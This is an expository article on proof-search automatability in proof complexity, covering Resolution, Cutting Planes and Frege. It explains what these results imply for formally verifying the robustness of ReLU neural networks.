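# Automatability of proof search and the formal verification of neural networks: when a polynomial-time prover exists

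## What it means for a prover to be efficient

A proof system is automatable if some algorithm finds a proof of every provable statement in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power (such as the square or cube) of the combined size of the statement and its shortest proof. The notion comes from proof complexity, the part of theoretical computer science that studies how long proofs have to be and how hard they are to find. Formal verification of neural networks is a younger and more practical field, in which researchers write programs that try to prove that a trained network has some property. For example, a program might try to prove that no slight change to a photograph of a stop sign changes the label, or that a collision-avoidance system never reports a clear path when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. These programs search for proofs, so theorems about proof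 search ought to limit what they can do. How tightly the theorems limit them depends on what one means by an efficient prover.

### Networks, robustness and verifiers

Most of the work concerns ReLU networks. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant (the bias), and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. In *Reluplex* (2017), a paper on an early verifier of that name, Katz, Barrett and colleagues write the values in layer i as Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ), where W holds the weights and B the biases. A unit is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function.

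A toy network from the same paper has one input x and two hidden units, and its output always equals its input because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. Proving that the output is at least 1 whenever x lies between 1 and 2 takes one line, because on that interval one unit is always active and the other always inactive, so the network reduces to y = x. Between −1 and 1 both units change state, and the prover has to split the proof into cases. With n units there can be up to 2ⁿ cases. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified have 300 ReLUs each, so there could be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, although in practice their program could ignore many of the units.

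The property that researchers study most is local robustness. Take an input x₀ that the network f puts in class y₀, and a distance ε. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the property in one line:

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε: argmaxⱼ f(x)ⱼ = y₀

The norm ‖·‖∞ measures the largest change in any single coordinate, so every pixel of an image may change by up to ε at once. Argmax picks the class with the highest score. Robustness is a special case of a more general kind of specification. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a specification as a pair (Φ, Ψ), and the verification problem is to decide whether the output satisfies Ψ for every input that satisfies Φ.

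A verifier is a program for this problem. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines a verifier as sound if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and complete if it produces one or the other for any network in a finite amount of time. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) instead call a verifier complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. They point out that a program that only searches for bad inputs, and returns "true" when it finds none, is then complete but unsound. Neither definition requires a verifier to be fast, so a program that checks all 2³⁰⁰ patterns is complete.

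### Certificates of failure and claims about all inputs

We can check whether an input breaks a network by running the network on it and looking at the label. Robustness is a claim about every input in a region, so even a million successful tests leave infinitely many inputs untested. In complexity theory, P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates of polynomial size that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, and coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have such certificates. Deciding whether some input within ε changes the label is in NP, and deciding whether the network is robust in that region is in coNP.

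The annual competition for verifiers runs on the same asymmetry. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that each specification file describes a counterexample, so that a tool proves the property by showing that nothing meets the description. A proof of robustness is therefore a refutation, a proof that a set of constraints has no solution. When two tools disagree, the organizers put the burden on the one that reports a violation. They run its input through the network and accept the report exactly if the input does what the tool claims. A tool that reports a proof faces no such test, and its answer stands unless a rival produces a counterexample. (A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, a wrong one costs 150, and a timeout scores zero, so it pays to be sound first and complete second.)

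A bad input is not obviously a short certificate, because inputs are real numbers and a real number may need any number of digits. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, noticed that earlier arguments had overlooked this and instead used a list of which ReLUs are active as the certificate. The list allows every ReLU to be replaced by linear constraints. An active unit must have a non-negative input and pass it on unchanged, while an inactive one must have an input of at most zero and output zero. The result is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time, and its solution is a violating input. One bit per ReLU is therefore enough to certify that a network fails. Certifying that it is robust requires ruling out every activation pattern, and the difficulty is doing so without listing them all.

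### Proof systems and the size of a proof

A general theory of such certificates needs a definition of proof that does not depend on any particular logic, and *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems* (Cook and Reckhow, 1979) provides one. Let L be the set of true statements of some kind, written as strings. A proof system for L is a function f, computable in polynomial time, whose values are exactly the members of L. If f(w) = A, then w is a proof of A, and its size is the number of symbols in w. For a textbook logic, f maps a valid derivation to its last line and any other string to some fixed true statement. The definition requires only that the system be sound, that every statement in L have a proof, and that proofs be checkable in polynomial time.

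L is usually the set of tautologies, the propositional formulas that are true under every assignment of truth values to their variables. The definition also covers many kinds of proof. Krajíček's *The Cook-Reckhow definition* notes that a refutation of "not A" counts as a proof of A, and that calculations with polynomial equations or linear inequalities also qualify as proofs. L can also be the set of true statements about ReLU networks with rational weights.

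A proof system can have proofs that are fast to check relative to their size but still very long. For example, a truth table proves a tautology with n variables by listing all 2ⁿ assignments. A computer can check the table in time polynomial in its size, but that size is exponential in n. Cook and Reckhow call a system polynomially bounded if every true statement has a proof whose size is at most a fixed polynomial in the size of the statement. They showed that a polynomially bounded system for tautologies exists if and only if NP = coNP, and they conjectured that no conventional system is polynomially bounded.

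### Automatability

Short proofs are useful to a prover only if it can find them. Bonet, Pitassi and Raz (2000) studied the problem of finding them in *On interpolation and automatization for Frege systems*, and later authors credit them with the definition the field now uses. A proof system is automatable if there are a constant c and an algorithm that, given any provable statement, outputs a proof of it in time (r + s)ᶜ, where r is the size of the statement and s is the size of its shortest proof in the system. The proof need not be the shortest, but it is at most polynomially longer, because an algorithm cannot write more symbols than it takes steps.

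The time bound includes s, the size of the shortest proof, because a prover has to write its proof down. If the shortest proof has a trillion symbols, no algorithm can print one in fewer than a trillion steps. A bound in r, the size of the formula, would attribute that time to the search when it is due to the proof system. Measuring time against r + s isolates the difficulty of the search. Bonet, Domingo and colleagues, in *Non-automatizability of bounded-depth Frege proofs*, measure time against s alone, but Atserias and Müller (2019), in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard*, observe that a refutation can leave parts of the formula unused and so be shorter than the formula itself, and the algorithm should at least have time to read its input.

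It is not obvious whether natural proof systems are automatable. Weak systems prove only simple facts, whose proofs should be easy to find. On the other hand, de Rezende remarks in the lectures *Automatability* (2026) that, in personal experience, finding proofs seems to require insight.

Gödel (1956) raised this question in a letter to John von Neumann, decades before the term for it existed. He noted that one can easily build a machine that decides, for any formula F of first-order logic and any number n, whether F has a proof of n symbols. Let φ(n) be the number of steps the machine needs in the worst case. Gödel asked how fast φ must grow for the best possible machine. If it grew only like k·n or k·n², he argued, a machine could replace the mathematician's thinking on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. One could pick n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there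 would be no point in thinking further about the problem. Gödel considered such slow growth quite possible, because the only lower bound he could see was k·n and some other problems in arithmetic can be solved in far fewer steps than trial and error requires.

Gödel's version differs from the modern one in that it concerns first-order logic, gives the machine the length n, and requires only a yes-or-no answer. The last two differences matter little, for reasons given below.

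### What P = NP would give

For any proof system, consider the problem of deciding whether a statement of length r has a proof of at most s symbols. *The Proof Analysis Problem* (2025) studies a version of this called the Proof Size Problem. The problem is in NP because the proof itself is the certificate, and the definition of a proof system guarantees that it can be checked quickly. Cook and Reckhow made the same observation about set theory, as a reason for mathematicians to care about P and NP. If P = NP, then some algorithm solves the problem in time polynomial in r + s.

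A "yes" answer shows that a proof exists but does not supply it. To find the proof, the prover can ask whether some proof of at most s symbols begins with a given string, which is also a question in NP. If P = NP, it can answer this in polynomial time and so build the proof from left to right, trying each letter of the alphabet in the next position and keeping one that still extends to a complete proof. It does not need to know s beforehand, because it can try 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, overshooting by at most a factor of two. The total time is polynomial in r + s, so if P = NP then every proof system is automatable. Proving unconditionally that some system is non-automatable would therefore prove that P and NP differ, which is why theorems against automatability carry a condition such as "unless P = NP".

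### Hard problems and hard searches

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a violating input is NP-complete. Atserias and Müller proved that finding near-shortest proofs is NP-hard in Resolution, the proof system behind most modern programs for propositional logic. The result about networks applies to any method, with running time measured in r, the size of the question, while the result about Resolution applies only to that format of proof, with running time measured in r + s. Because of these differences, the two results can't be combined into a single verdict that verification is intractable.

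Neither kind of hardness implies the other. Truth tables show this in one direction. Deciding whether a formula is a tautology is coNP-hard, yet the truth-table system is trivially automatable, because a prover can just write out the table. This takes time exponential in r but polynomial in s, since every proof in the system is exponentially long.

Conversely, a proof system may not be automatable even when it is easy to decide which of its statements are true. For example, a proof that a whole number is composite can be a pair of smaller numbers whose product is that number. Every composite number has a short proof of this kind, which can be checked with a single multiplication. Automating this system means factoring, so if factoring is hard, the system is not automatable. But deciding whether a number is composite is easy, because polynomial-time primality tests can do it without finding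 factors.

Unless P = NP, NP-completeness rules out a complete verifier for networks that always finishes in time polynomial in r, but not one that is fast whenever a short proof exists. The theorem on Resolution concerns the worst case over all formulas, and the formulas that arise from trained networks may or may not be easier. A prover can also search for proofs in a different system. A proof system is called weakly automatable if all its proofs can be efficiently translated into another system that is automatable, so a negative result about one system does not necessarily carry over to stronger ones.

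### Three ways to fail

A prover of neural network properties can fail because no short proof exists, because a short proof exists but no efficient search finds it, or because the statement it proves is not the intended one.

The pigeonhole principle is the standard example of a true statement that lacks short proofs in some proof systems. It states that n pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n − 1 holes. Krajíček recounts Haken's proof that Resolution proofs of the principle must be exponentially long, and Buss's discovery of polynomial-size proofs in Frege systems, the ordinary textbook calculi. A Resolution prover would need a stronger proof system here, because better search cannot make the shortest Resolution proof any shorter. Whether some proof system has polynomial-size proofs of every true statement about ReLU networks is again the question whether NP = coNP,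 since deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete.

A proof system with a richer language tends to have shorter proofs that are harder to find. Krajíček notes that nobody has ruled out a world in which every tautology has a short proof but finding it may still be difficult. Unless P = NP, no single system can both give every true statement a short proof and be automatable. If a system did both, one could decide any statement by running the automating algorithm for a suitable polynomial number of steps and declaring the statement false if no proof had appeared. That would put a coNP-complete problem in P. The argument applies to both tautologies and specifications of ReLU networks. It concerns only the worst case, so a particular network may still have a proof that is short and easy to find.

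The remaining failure, which no result about P and NP would fix, is that verifiers reason about a network as a function on the real numbers, whereas a deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, where the order of operations can change the result. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which in double precision equals 0 if the computer works from left to right and rounds down, but 1 if it subtracts first. They built networks that detect such features of the machine they run on and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to this attack, including those whose proofs about the real-valued function were correct. They think a verifier should prove that, for every input in the region, every output the deployment environment can produce gives the right class.

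The competition has had a milder form of this problem. In earlier years, its organizers accepted counterexamples that met the specification only within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem, because a property can hold as written but fail once its constraints are loosened, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be right. In 2026 the organizers checked inputs exactly. A counterexample whose outputs missed the stated condition by at most 10⁻⁴ still earned full points, but it no longer counted against a tool that had proved the property. The reference program that computes those outputs also works in finite precision, so the verdict for inputs very near the boundary depends on the software.

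## Finding short Resolution proofs is NP-hard

The sharpest theorem about finding proofs concerns Resolution, a system simple enough to use by hand. It refutes formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF). A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause joins literals with "or", and a CNF formula joins clauses with "and". From a clause x ∨ A and a clause ¬x ∨ B, where A and B stand for the remaining literals, the Resolution rule derives A ∨ B. The rule is sound because an assignment that satisfies both premises must satisfy B if x is true and A if x is false. A refutation is a list of clauses that ends with the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies. Each clause on the list either belongs to the formula or follows from earlier ones. (Atserias and Müller also allow a line to contain extra literals, which only weakens it.)

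de Rezende uses a small example with the clauses x₁ ∨ x₂, ¬x₂, ¬x₁ ∨ x₃ and ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃. The refutation has seven lines:

1. x₁ ∨ x₂ (given)
2. ¬x₂ (given)
3. ¬x₁ ∨ x₃ (given)
4. ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ (given)
5. x₁ (from 1 and 2)
6. ¬x₁ (from 3 and 4)
7. the empty clause (from 5 and 6)

No refutation is shorter. If we drop any of the four clauses, some assignment satisfies the other three, so a refutation needs all four, and combining four clauses two at a time takes at least three steps. We can also refute the formula mechanically by branching on every variable in turn, which takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 lines for n variables, or 15 here. This works for any unsatisfiable CNF formula, so every such formula has a Resolution refutation, but the length of the shortest one varies.

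Most modern SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a CNF formula has a satisfying assignment, search for such refutations. *Automating Algebraic Proof Systems is NP-Hard* (de Rezende, Göös and colleagues, 2022) notes that a solver using conflict-driven clause learning, the standard method, produces a Resolution refutation whenever it runs without preprocessing on an unsatisfiable formula. Such a solver must be slow on formulas that have only long refutations. If Resolution is not automatable, the solver must also be slow on some formulas that have short ones.

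### The gap

Atserias and Müller gave a polynomial-time procedure that turns any formula F with at most three literals per clause into another CNF formula G(F). Let r be the size of G(F), counted in literals, and let s be the length of its shortest Resolution refutation. Then there are constants c and d such that:

- if F is satisfiable, s < rᶜ;
- if F is unsatisfiable, s > 2^(r^(1/d)).

The exponents c and d can be made arbitrarily close to 1 and 2, respectively. If they were exactly 1 and 2, a formula G(F) of size one million would have either a refutation of fewer than a million lines or none with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ lines or fewer. Deciding whether F is satisfiable is the NP-complete problem 3-SAT, so telling which case holds for G(F) is NP-hard. Even estimating the length of the shortest refutation to within a factor of 2^(r^(1/2−ε)) is therefore NP-hard, for any ε > 0.

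### A formula about refutations

The construction starts from a formula REF(F, s), which is satisfiable exactly when F has a Resolution refutation of length s. For each line of an alleged refutation, its variables record which literals the line contains and whether it comes from a clause of F or, if not, which two earlier lines it is derived from and the variable resolved on. The clauses of REF(F, s) require these records to describe a valid refutation. For example, a line can only be derived from earlier lines, a derived line must contain every literal of its premises except the two resolved away, and the last line must be empty.

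For the four-clause example and s = 7, REF(F, s) has 217 variables, and the refutation above gives an assignment that satisfies it. REF(F, 6) is unsatisfiable because F has no six-line refutation, and a refutation of REF(F, 6) would prove this. In general, a refutation of REF(F, s) proves a lower bound on the length of refutations of F.

### When F is satisfiable

A satisfiable F has no refutation of any length, so REF(F, s) is unsatisfiable for every s. Pudlák had found a short refutation of REF(F, s) years earlier. Given an assignment α that satisfies F, the refutation shows, line by line from 1 to s, that each line of the alleged proof contains a literal that is true under α. This contradicts the requirement that the last line be empty.

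If line u comes from a clause of F, it contains a true literal because α satisfies that clause. Suppose line u comes from two earlier lines by the rule on xᵢ, and α makes xᵢ true. One of the premises contains ¬xᵢ, which is false. The true literal in that premise must be a different one, so it also appears in line u. If α makes xᵢ false, the same argument works with the other premise.

Resolution can express all of this with one clause for each line u, stating that u contains at least one of the literals true under α. Atserias and Müller calculate that the refutation has on the order of (snm)² lines, where n is the number of variables of F and m the number of clauses. The argument shows that a short refutation exists, but writing it down requires α, and an algorithm searching for the refutation is given only the formula.

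### When F is unsatisfiable

In this case Atserias and Müller need REF(F, s) to have no short refutation. If F has a refutation of length s, REF(F, s) is satisfiable and so has no refutation. Otherwise REF(F, s) is unsatisfiable, and they have to show that every refutation of it is long.

The index-width of a clause is the number of lines of the alleged proof that it mentions. A refutation of REF(F, s), read backwards from the empty clause, gives a way to question someone who pretends to have a refutation of F. The questioner asks about one variable at a time, may forget old answers, and wins by catching the pretender breaking one of the rules. If every clause has index-width below w, the questioner remembers answers about fewer than w lines at once.

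The pretender can bluff by copying from the mechanical refutation, a binary tree with 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 lines that exists because F is unsatisfiable. The pretender divides the s lines into levels that match the levels of the tree. When a question concerns a new line, the pretender picks an unused node on the matching level and answers according to that node. Below the top of the tree, every level has room for at least 3w lines, enough for the lines under discussion and the two premises of each. The pretender therefore never runs out of nodes, although the whole tree would not fit into s lines. So every refutation of REF(F, s) has index-width at least w when s is between 6nw and 2ⁿ.

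de Rezende and colleagues later found a simpler argument for this step, which uses the pigeonhole principle. They arrange the alleged proof in layers of n² lines. The lines of one layer need 2n² premises between them, while the next layer has only n² lines to offer, so giving every line its own premises would mean putting 2n² pigeons into n² holes. That is impossible, but Resolution refutations with narrow clauses cannot establish that it is. Known lower bounds for the pigeonhole principle then carry over.

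Large index-width does not by itself make a refutation long, so Atserias and Müller changed the formula to get a lower bound on length. The relativized version, RREF(F, s), has an extra variable for each line that switches the line on or off, and it puts no conditions on the content of lines that are off. Suppose RREF(F, 13nw) has a refutation with at most 2^(2w/5) clauses. We flip a coin for every line to decide whether it is on, and give random values to all the variables of the lines that are off. A literal about any given line becomes true with probability at least 1/4, and a clause with a true literal disappears from the refutation. A clause that mentions w or more lines therefore survives with probability at most (3/4)ʷ, or about 2^(−0.415w). For large w, this is small enough that some outcome of these random choices removes every such clause and still leaves at least 6nw lines on.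 The remaining clauses give a refutation of REF for those lines with index-width below w, which the bluffing argument rules out.

With w = n, the formula G(F) is RREF(F, 13n²), and its refutations have more than 2^(2n/5) lines when F is unsatisfiable. The exponents near 1 and 2 come from choosing w to be a large power of n. The size of the formula then grows roughly as w², because each line needs a variable for every other line it might use. When F is satisfiable, the short refutation also has roughly w² lines, or about r, while the lower bound for unsatisfiable F is exponential in w, which is about √r. Atserias and Müller tried hard to prove the same lower bound for REF itself but failed, and Garlík proved it soon afterwards.

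### From a prover to a SAT solver

Suppose Resolution is automatable. Then we can decide whether F is satisfiable by computing G(F) and running the automating algorithm on it for the maximum time it would take if G(F) had a refutation of length rᶜ. We answer "satisfiable" if the algorithm returns a refutation in that time and "unsatisfiable" otherwise. If F is satisfiable, the short refutation exists, so the algorithm must return a refutation in time. If F is unsatisfiable, every refutation of G(F) is too long to write down in the time allowed. This procedure solves 3-SAT in polynomial time, so P = NP.

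The gap is wide enough to rule out slower algorithms too, under stronger assumptions. If an algorithm automated Resolution in quasi-polynomial time, every problem in NP would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm, and the same holds for subexponential time. Subexponential here means 2^(N^o(1)), where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of N, so a running time of 2^√N does not count. All three implications also hold in reverse, so no weaker assumption would give the same results.

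### Earlier results

Before this theorem, Iwama had proved in 1997 that computing the minimum length of a Resolution refutation is NP-hard. Alekhnovich, Buss, Moran and Pitassi then showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this length to within a constant factor unless P = NP. But an automating algorithm may return a refutation polynomially longer than the shortest one, such as s² lines when the shortest has s, so neither result rules out such an algorithm.

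Alekhnovich and Razborov (2001) were the first to give strong evidence against automatability itself. They started from the problem of finding an input with as few 1s as possible that makes a monotone circuit output 1. A monotone circuit has "and" and "or" gates but no negation. Let k be the minimum number of 1s. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) times a polynomial in the input size, where f may grow arbitrarily fast. The circuit problem is complete for the class W[P], and researchers in parameterized complexity believe that it is not fixed-parameter tractable. Alekhnovich and Razborov showed that if Resolution were automatable, the circuit problem would be fixed-parameter tractable. Their algorithm was randomized, and others later made it deterministic.

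This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, since if P = NP the circuit problem is easy. Alekhnovich and Razborov's method also works equally well for tree-like Resolution, in which a proof must derive a clause again each time it uses it. Beame and Pitassi had already automated tree-like Resolution in quasi-polynomial time, so no argument that covers both systems could rule out a quasi-polynomial algorithm for general Resolution. Alekhnovich and Razborov called ruling out such an algorithm their main open problem, and it remained open until 2019.

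Others have sharpened the bounds by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) or its randomized version, neither of which the theorem of Atserias and Müller needs. Under ETH, Mertz, Pitassi and Wei (2019), in *Short Proofs Are Hard to Find*, ruled out running times of n^f(n) for both general and tree-like Resolution whenever f grows more slowly than about the seventh root of log log n. Also under ETH, de Rezende (2021), in *Automating Tree-Like Resolution in Time n^o(log n) Is ETH-Hard*, showed that the Beame–Pitassi algorithm is optimal. Under the randomized version, Carenini and de Rezende (2025) proved a nearly matching bound for a tree-like system with slightly richer lines.

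### Other proof systems

The construction has been easy to adapt to other proof systems. In each system, a satisfiable F must still lead to a short refutation and an unsatisfiable F only to long ones. The second condition is harder to meet, because a stronger system might have short refutations where Resolution has none. The usual solution is lifting, which replaces variables of the formula with small functions of new variables. With well-chosen functions, a lower bound on width for Resolution becomes a lower bound on length for the stronger system.

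Göös, Koroth and colleagues (2020), in *Automating Cutting Planes is NP-Hard*, extended the hardness result to Cutting Planes, whose lines are linear inequalities with integer coefficients. Besides adding inequalities, Cutting Planes allows rounding. For example, 2x + 2y ≥ 1 implies x + y ≥ 1 when x and y are whole numbers. An existing lifting theorem already turned ordinary width, the number of literals in a clause, into Cutting Planes length. It could not be used here because the refutations of REF have wide clauses even when F is satisfiable, so lifting would have made them long in both cases and removed the gap. Göös and colleagues instead proved a lifting theorem for index-width, which stays constant when F is satisfiable. Their lower bound holds even if a proof may use any sound inference from two inequalities to a third. Their result for tree-like Cutting Planes needs a stronger assumption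 about the hardness of a covering problem on sets.

de Rezende and colleagues treated two algebraic systems, Nullstellensatz and Polynomial Calculus. Both write a clause as a polynomial equation, so that x₁ ∨ x₂ becomes (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) = 0, and both aim to derive 1 = 0. Nullstellensatz does so in a single identity that combines the given equations, while Polynomial Calculus proceeds line by line. The authors suspected that REF has no short Nullstellensatz refutation even when F is satisfiable, so they replaced it with a formula about tree-like refutations of F. A single formula then works for Resolution, Nullstellensatz and Polynomial Calculus, over any field.

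The first versions of that paper also claimed the result for Sherali–Adams, a system that reasons with polynomial inequalities and corresponds to a family of linear programs. The authors later found that one of their lemmas fails for this system, and they withdrew the claim in June 2022. It is open whether Sherali–Adams is automatable, and whether Sum-of-Squares, a stronger system based on semidefinite programming, is. de Rezende listed both questions as open in August 2026.

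Itsykson and Riazanov prove in *Automating OBDD proofs is NP-hard* (2022) that a proof system based on ordered binary decision diagrams is not automatable unless P = NP. Each line of a proof is a diagram, a graph that computes a yes-or-no function by testing variables in a fixed order, and the inference rules combine two diagrams with "and" or weaken one. Bell proved the same result for two restricted forms of Resolution, and Garlík proved it for Res(k), where a line may contain conjunctions of up to k literals in place of single literals.

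All of these results concern refuting CNF formulas, except the one in Papamakarios (2024), *Depth-d Frege Systems Are Not Automatable Unless P = NP*. A depth-d Frege system is a textbook calculus that limits how many layers of "and" and "or" a formula may have, and Resolution counts as the case d = 1. Papamakarios proved that such systems are NP-hard to automate for every d, but the inputs are sets of depth-d formulas, which for d above 1 need not be clauses. An algorithm could conceivably automate these systems on CNF formulas and fail only on deeper ones. Arteche, de Rezende and colleagues (2026) report in *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* that NP-hardness over CNF formulas is still unknown, and they give reasons why the original construction will not settle it.

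### Which formulas are hard

The theorem implies that, unless P = NP, every fast prover for Resolution fails on some formulas with short refutations. The formulas in the proof encode statements about refutations, and they are enormous. If F has 100 variables, G(F) describes a proof of 130,000 lines and needs about 34 billion variables just to record which lines follow from which. Pudlák's refutation then takes nearly 10¹⁴ steps, while the lower bound for the unsatisfiable case, taken at face value, is 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹². The theorem therefore does not yet separate the two cases at that size. With 200 variables it does, because the refutation takes about 5 × 10¹⁵ steps and the lower bound is about 10²⁴.

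Even within this family, a refutation is hard to find only if F is hard to solve. Anyone who has a satisfying assignment of F can write down Pudlák's refutation in polynomial time. Conversely, *The Proof Analysis Problem* gives an algorithm that extracts a satisfying assignment from any short Resolution refutation of REF, for s at least n³. These short refutations in effect encode solutions to SAT problems, many of which are easy to solve in practice.

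The theorem leaves open how hard it is to find refutations of the formulas that people want to refute. There is no particular reason to expect a formula that encodes a trained network and a robustness specification to resemble G(F). But the theorem does imply that, unless P = NP, no Resolution-based solver can be guaranteed to be fast on every formula that has a short refutation. Such a guarantee could still be possible for a restricted class of formulas.

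### Weak automatability

Resolution is weakly automatable if some algorithm can refute every unsatisfiable formula F in another fixed proof system, in time polynomial in the size of F and the length of its shortest Resolution refutation. This property is more relevant to someone who only wants to know that a formula is unsatisfiable, and nobody knows whether Resolution has it.

Pudlák found an equivalent condition that does not mention a second proof system. The condition is that some polynomial-time procedure, given a formula F and a length s, answers "unsatisfiable" if F has a Resolution refutation of length at most s, and "satisfiable" if F is satisfiable. The length is written as s symbols so that the running time may grow with s. If F is unsatisfiable but has only longer refutations, either answer is acceptable. Such a procedure gives a proof system. Since it never answers "unsatisfiable"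 for a satisfiable formula, any s for which it gives that answer is a proof that F is unsatisfiable, and anyone can check the proof by running the procedure.

The formulas G(F) do not rule out weak automatability. When F is unsatisfiable, G(F) is typically also unsatisfiable but has only very long refutations, and on such formulas the procedure may give either answer. Ruling out weak automatability in the same way would require a construction in which G(F) is satisfiable whenever F is unsatisfiable. Atserias and Müller point out that such a construction is unlikely to exist. A satisfying assignment of G(F) would then be a short certificate that F is unsatisfiable, which would put 3-SAT in coNP and make NP equal to coNP.

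The extensions to other systems exclude some choices for the second proof system. In the construction of Göös and colleagues, if F is satisfiable, the constructed formula has a short Resolution refutation, and if F is unsatisfiable, even its Cutting Planes refutations are all long. So finding Cutting Planes refutations is NP-hard even for formulas that have short Resolution refutations. The same holds for Polynomial Calculus. For much stronger systems, such as Frege, cryptographic assumptions rule out weak automatability altogether, but that method does not apply to Resolution.

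The main evidence against weak automatability for Resolution comes from parity games. In a parity game, two players move a token forever along the edges of a finite graph with numbered nodes, and the winner depends on whether the largest number that recurs infinitely often is even or odd. Beckmann, Pudlák and Thapen proved that if Resolution is weakly automatable, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide who wins. Calude and colleagues found a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm in 2017, so a polynomial-time one may well exist, though nobody has found one.

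## Proof search in the stronger logics that proof assistants use

Most AI provers write proofs for a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. Few search for Resolution refutations. Lean's logic is far stronger than Resolution, and strong enough for nearly all of mathematics. A stronger logic can make proofs exponentially shorter, but it also gives a prover more choices at each step. The pigeonhole principle is an example of both effects.

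### Pigeons, holes and longer formulas

Let the variable p(i, j) mean that pigeon i sits in hole j, for n pigeons and n − 1 holes. One clause per pigeon requires it to sit in some hole, and one clause for each hole and each pair of pigeons forbids the pair from sharing that hole. With 22 pigeons, this makes 462 variables and 4,873 clauses. No assignment satisfies all the clauses, but by Haken's theorem the length of the shortest Resolution refutation grows exponentially with n.

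A person would refute the clauses by counting. *Lecture 3* (Marquez, 2025), a set of notes from a course by Pitassi, shows how to do this in Cutting Planes, a proof system that uses integer inequalities. Each hole holds at most one pigeon, so summing over the n − 1 holes gives a total of at most n − 1. Each pigeon has at least one hole, so summing over the n pigeons gives a total of at least n, which is a contradiction. Resolution uses clauses, which cannot express such totals compactly.

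The lines of a Frege proof can be any formulas built from "and", "or" and "not". A Frege system has finitely many axiom schemes and rules, and the choice of rules affects proof size only polynomially. In *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle*, Buss (1987) used such formulas to carry out the counting argument in proofs of polynomial size. The formulas need to be deep, because Håstad proved that with only d layers of "and" and "or", any proof of the pigeonhole principle has size at least exponential in roughly n^(1/(4d−2)).

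Extended Frege also lets a proof give names to intermediate formulas. Cook and Reckhow had used this for an earlier short proof, which removes one pigeon and one hole at a time. If pigeon i sits in the last hole, it moves to the hole of the last pigeon, who leaves. The new arrangement is

q(i, j) = p(i, j) ∨ (p(i, n−1) ∧ p(n, j)).

If the p variables satisfied all the clauses for n pigeons, the q variables would satisfy those for n − 1. Repeating the step leads to two pigeons in one hole, which is plainly impossible. Each definition mentions three variables of the round before, so without names the formulas would triple in size every round. For 22 pigeons, the last formula would contain 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, variable occurrences, whereas Extended Frege needs just 3,080 names. (The tripling is avoidable: Buss (2015), in *Quasipolynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle*,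 rewrote the argument as Frege proofs of quasi-polynomial size.)

These proofs are short, but a prover has to find them among many more candidates. Over n variables there are only 3ⁿ different clauses, if we ignore those that contain a variable and its negation. A typical Frege rule derives B from A and "A implies B", so a prover that works backward from B has to choose A, which can be any formula. In Extended Frege it also has to find useful definitions. Nearly all the difficulty in Cook and Reckhow's proof is in finding the definition of q(i, j), because the rest is a routine check of cases.

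### Short proofs that nobody can rule out

Researchers know of true statements that have only long proofs in Resolution, but nobody knows of any for Frege. In *Exponential Lower Bounds for AC0-Frege Imply Superpolynomial Frege Lower Bounds*, Filmus, Pitassi and Santhanam call proving any superpolynomial lower bound for Frege proofs a longstanding open problem. They also show how to turn polynomial-size Frege proofs into constant-depth proofs of subexponential size, so a strong enough lower bound for constant-depth Frege would imply a superpolynomial one for Frege. No superpolynomial lower bound is known even for constant-depth Frege with parity gates, which test whether an odd number of inputs are true.

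Extended Frege is at least as strong, so the same gap in knowledge applies to it. Li (2025) notes in *On the Time Complexity of Feasible Proofs* that no one has ruled out that every tautology φ has an Extended Frege proof of size O(|φ|³), where |φ| is the size of φ.

If a network computes with finite precision, its robustness is a claim about finitely many bits, and we can write it as a propositional formula of size polynomial in the size of the network. So nobody can currently rule out that every robust network of this kind has an Extended Frege proof of its robustness whose size is cubic in the size of the formula. If every such network did, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt but cannot refute. Even a proof of cubic size could be impractical, because a formula with a million symbols could need a proof with 10¹⁸ symbols.

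### Breaking codes with a prover

The lack of lower bounds also means that Atserias and Müller's method can't be applied directly, because it needs formulas whose refutations are all long. The evidence against automating strong systems comes instead from cryptography, through a property called feasible interpolation.

Feasible interpolation concerns unsatisfiable formulas of the form A(x, z) ∧ B(y, z), whose two parts share only the variables z. For any fixed value α of z, at least one of A(x, α) and B(y, α) is unsatisfiable, since otherwise we could satisfy both together. A proof system has feasible interpolation if every such formula has a circuit, of size polynomial in the length of its shortest refutation in that system, that takes α and identifies an unsatisfiable part.

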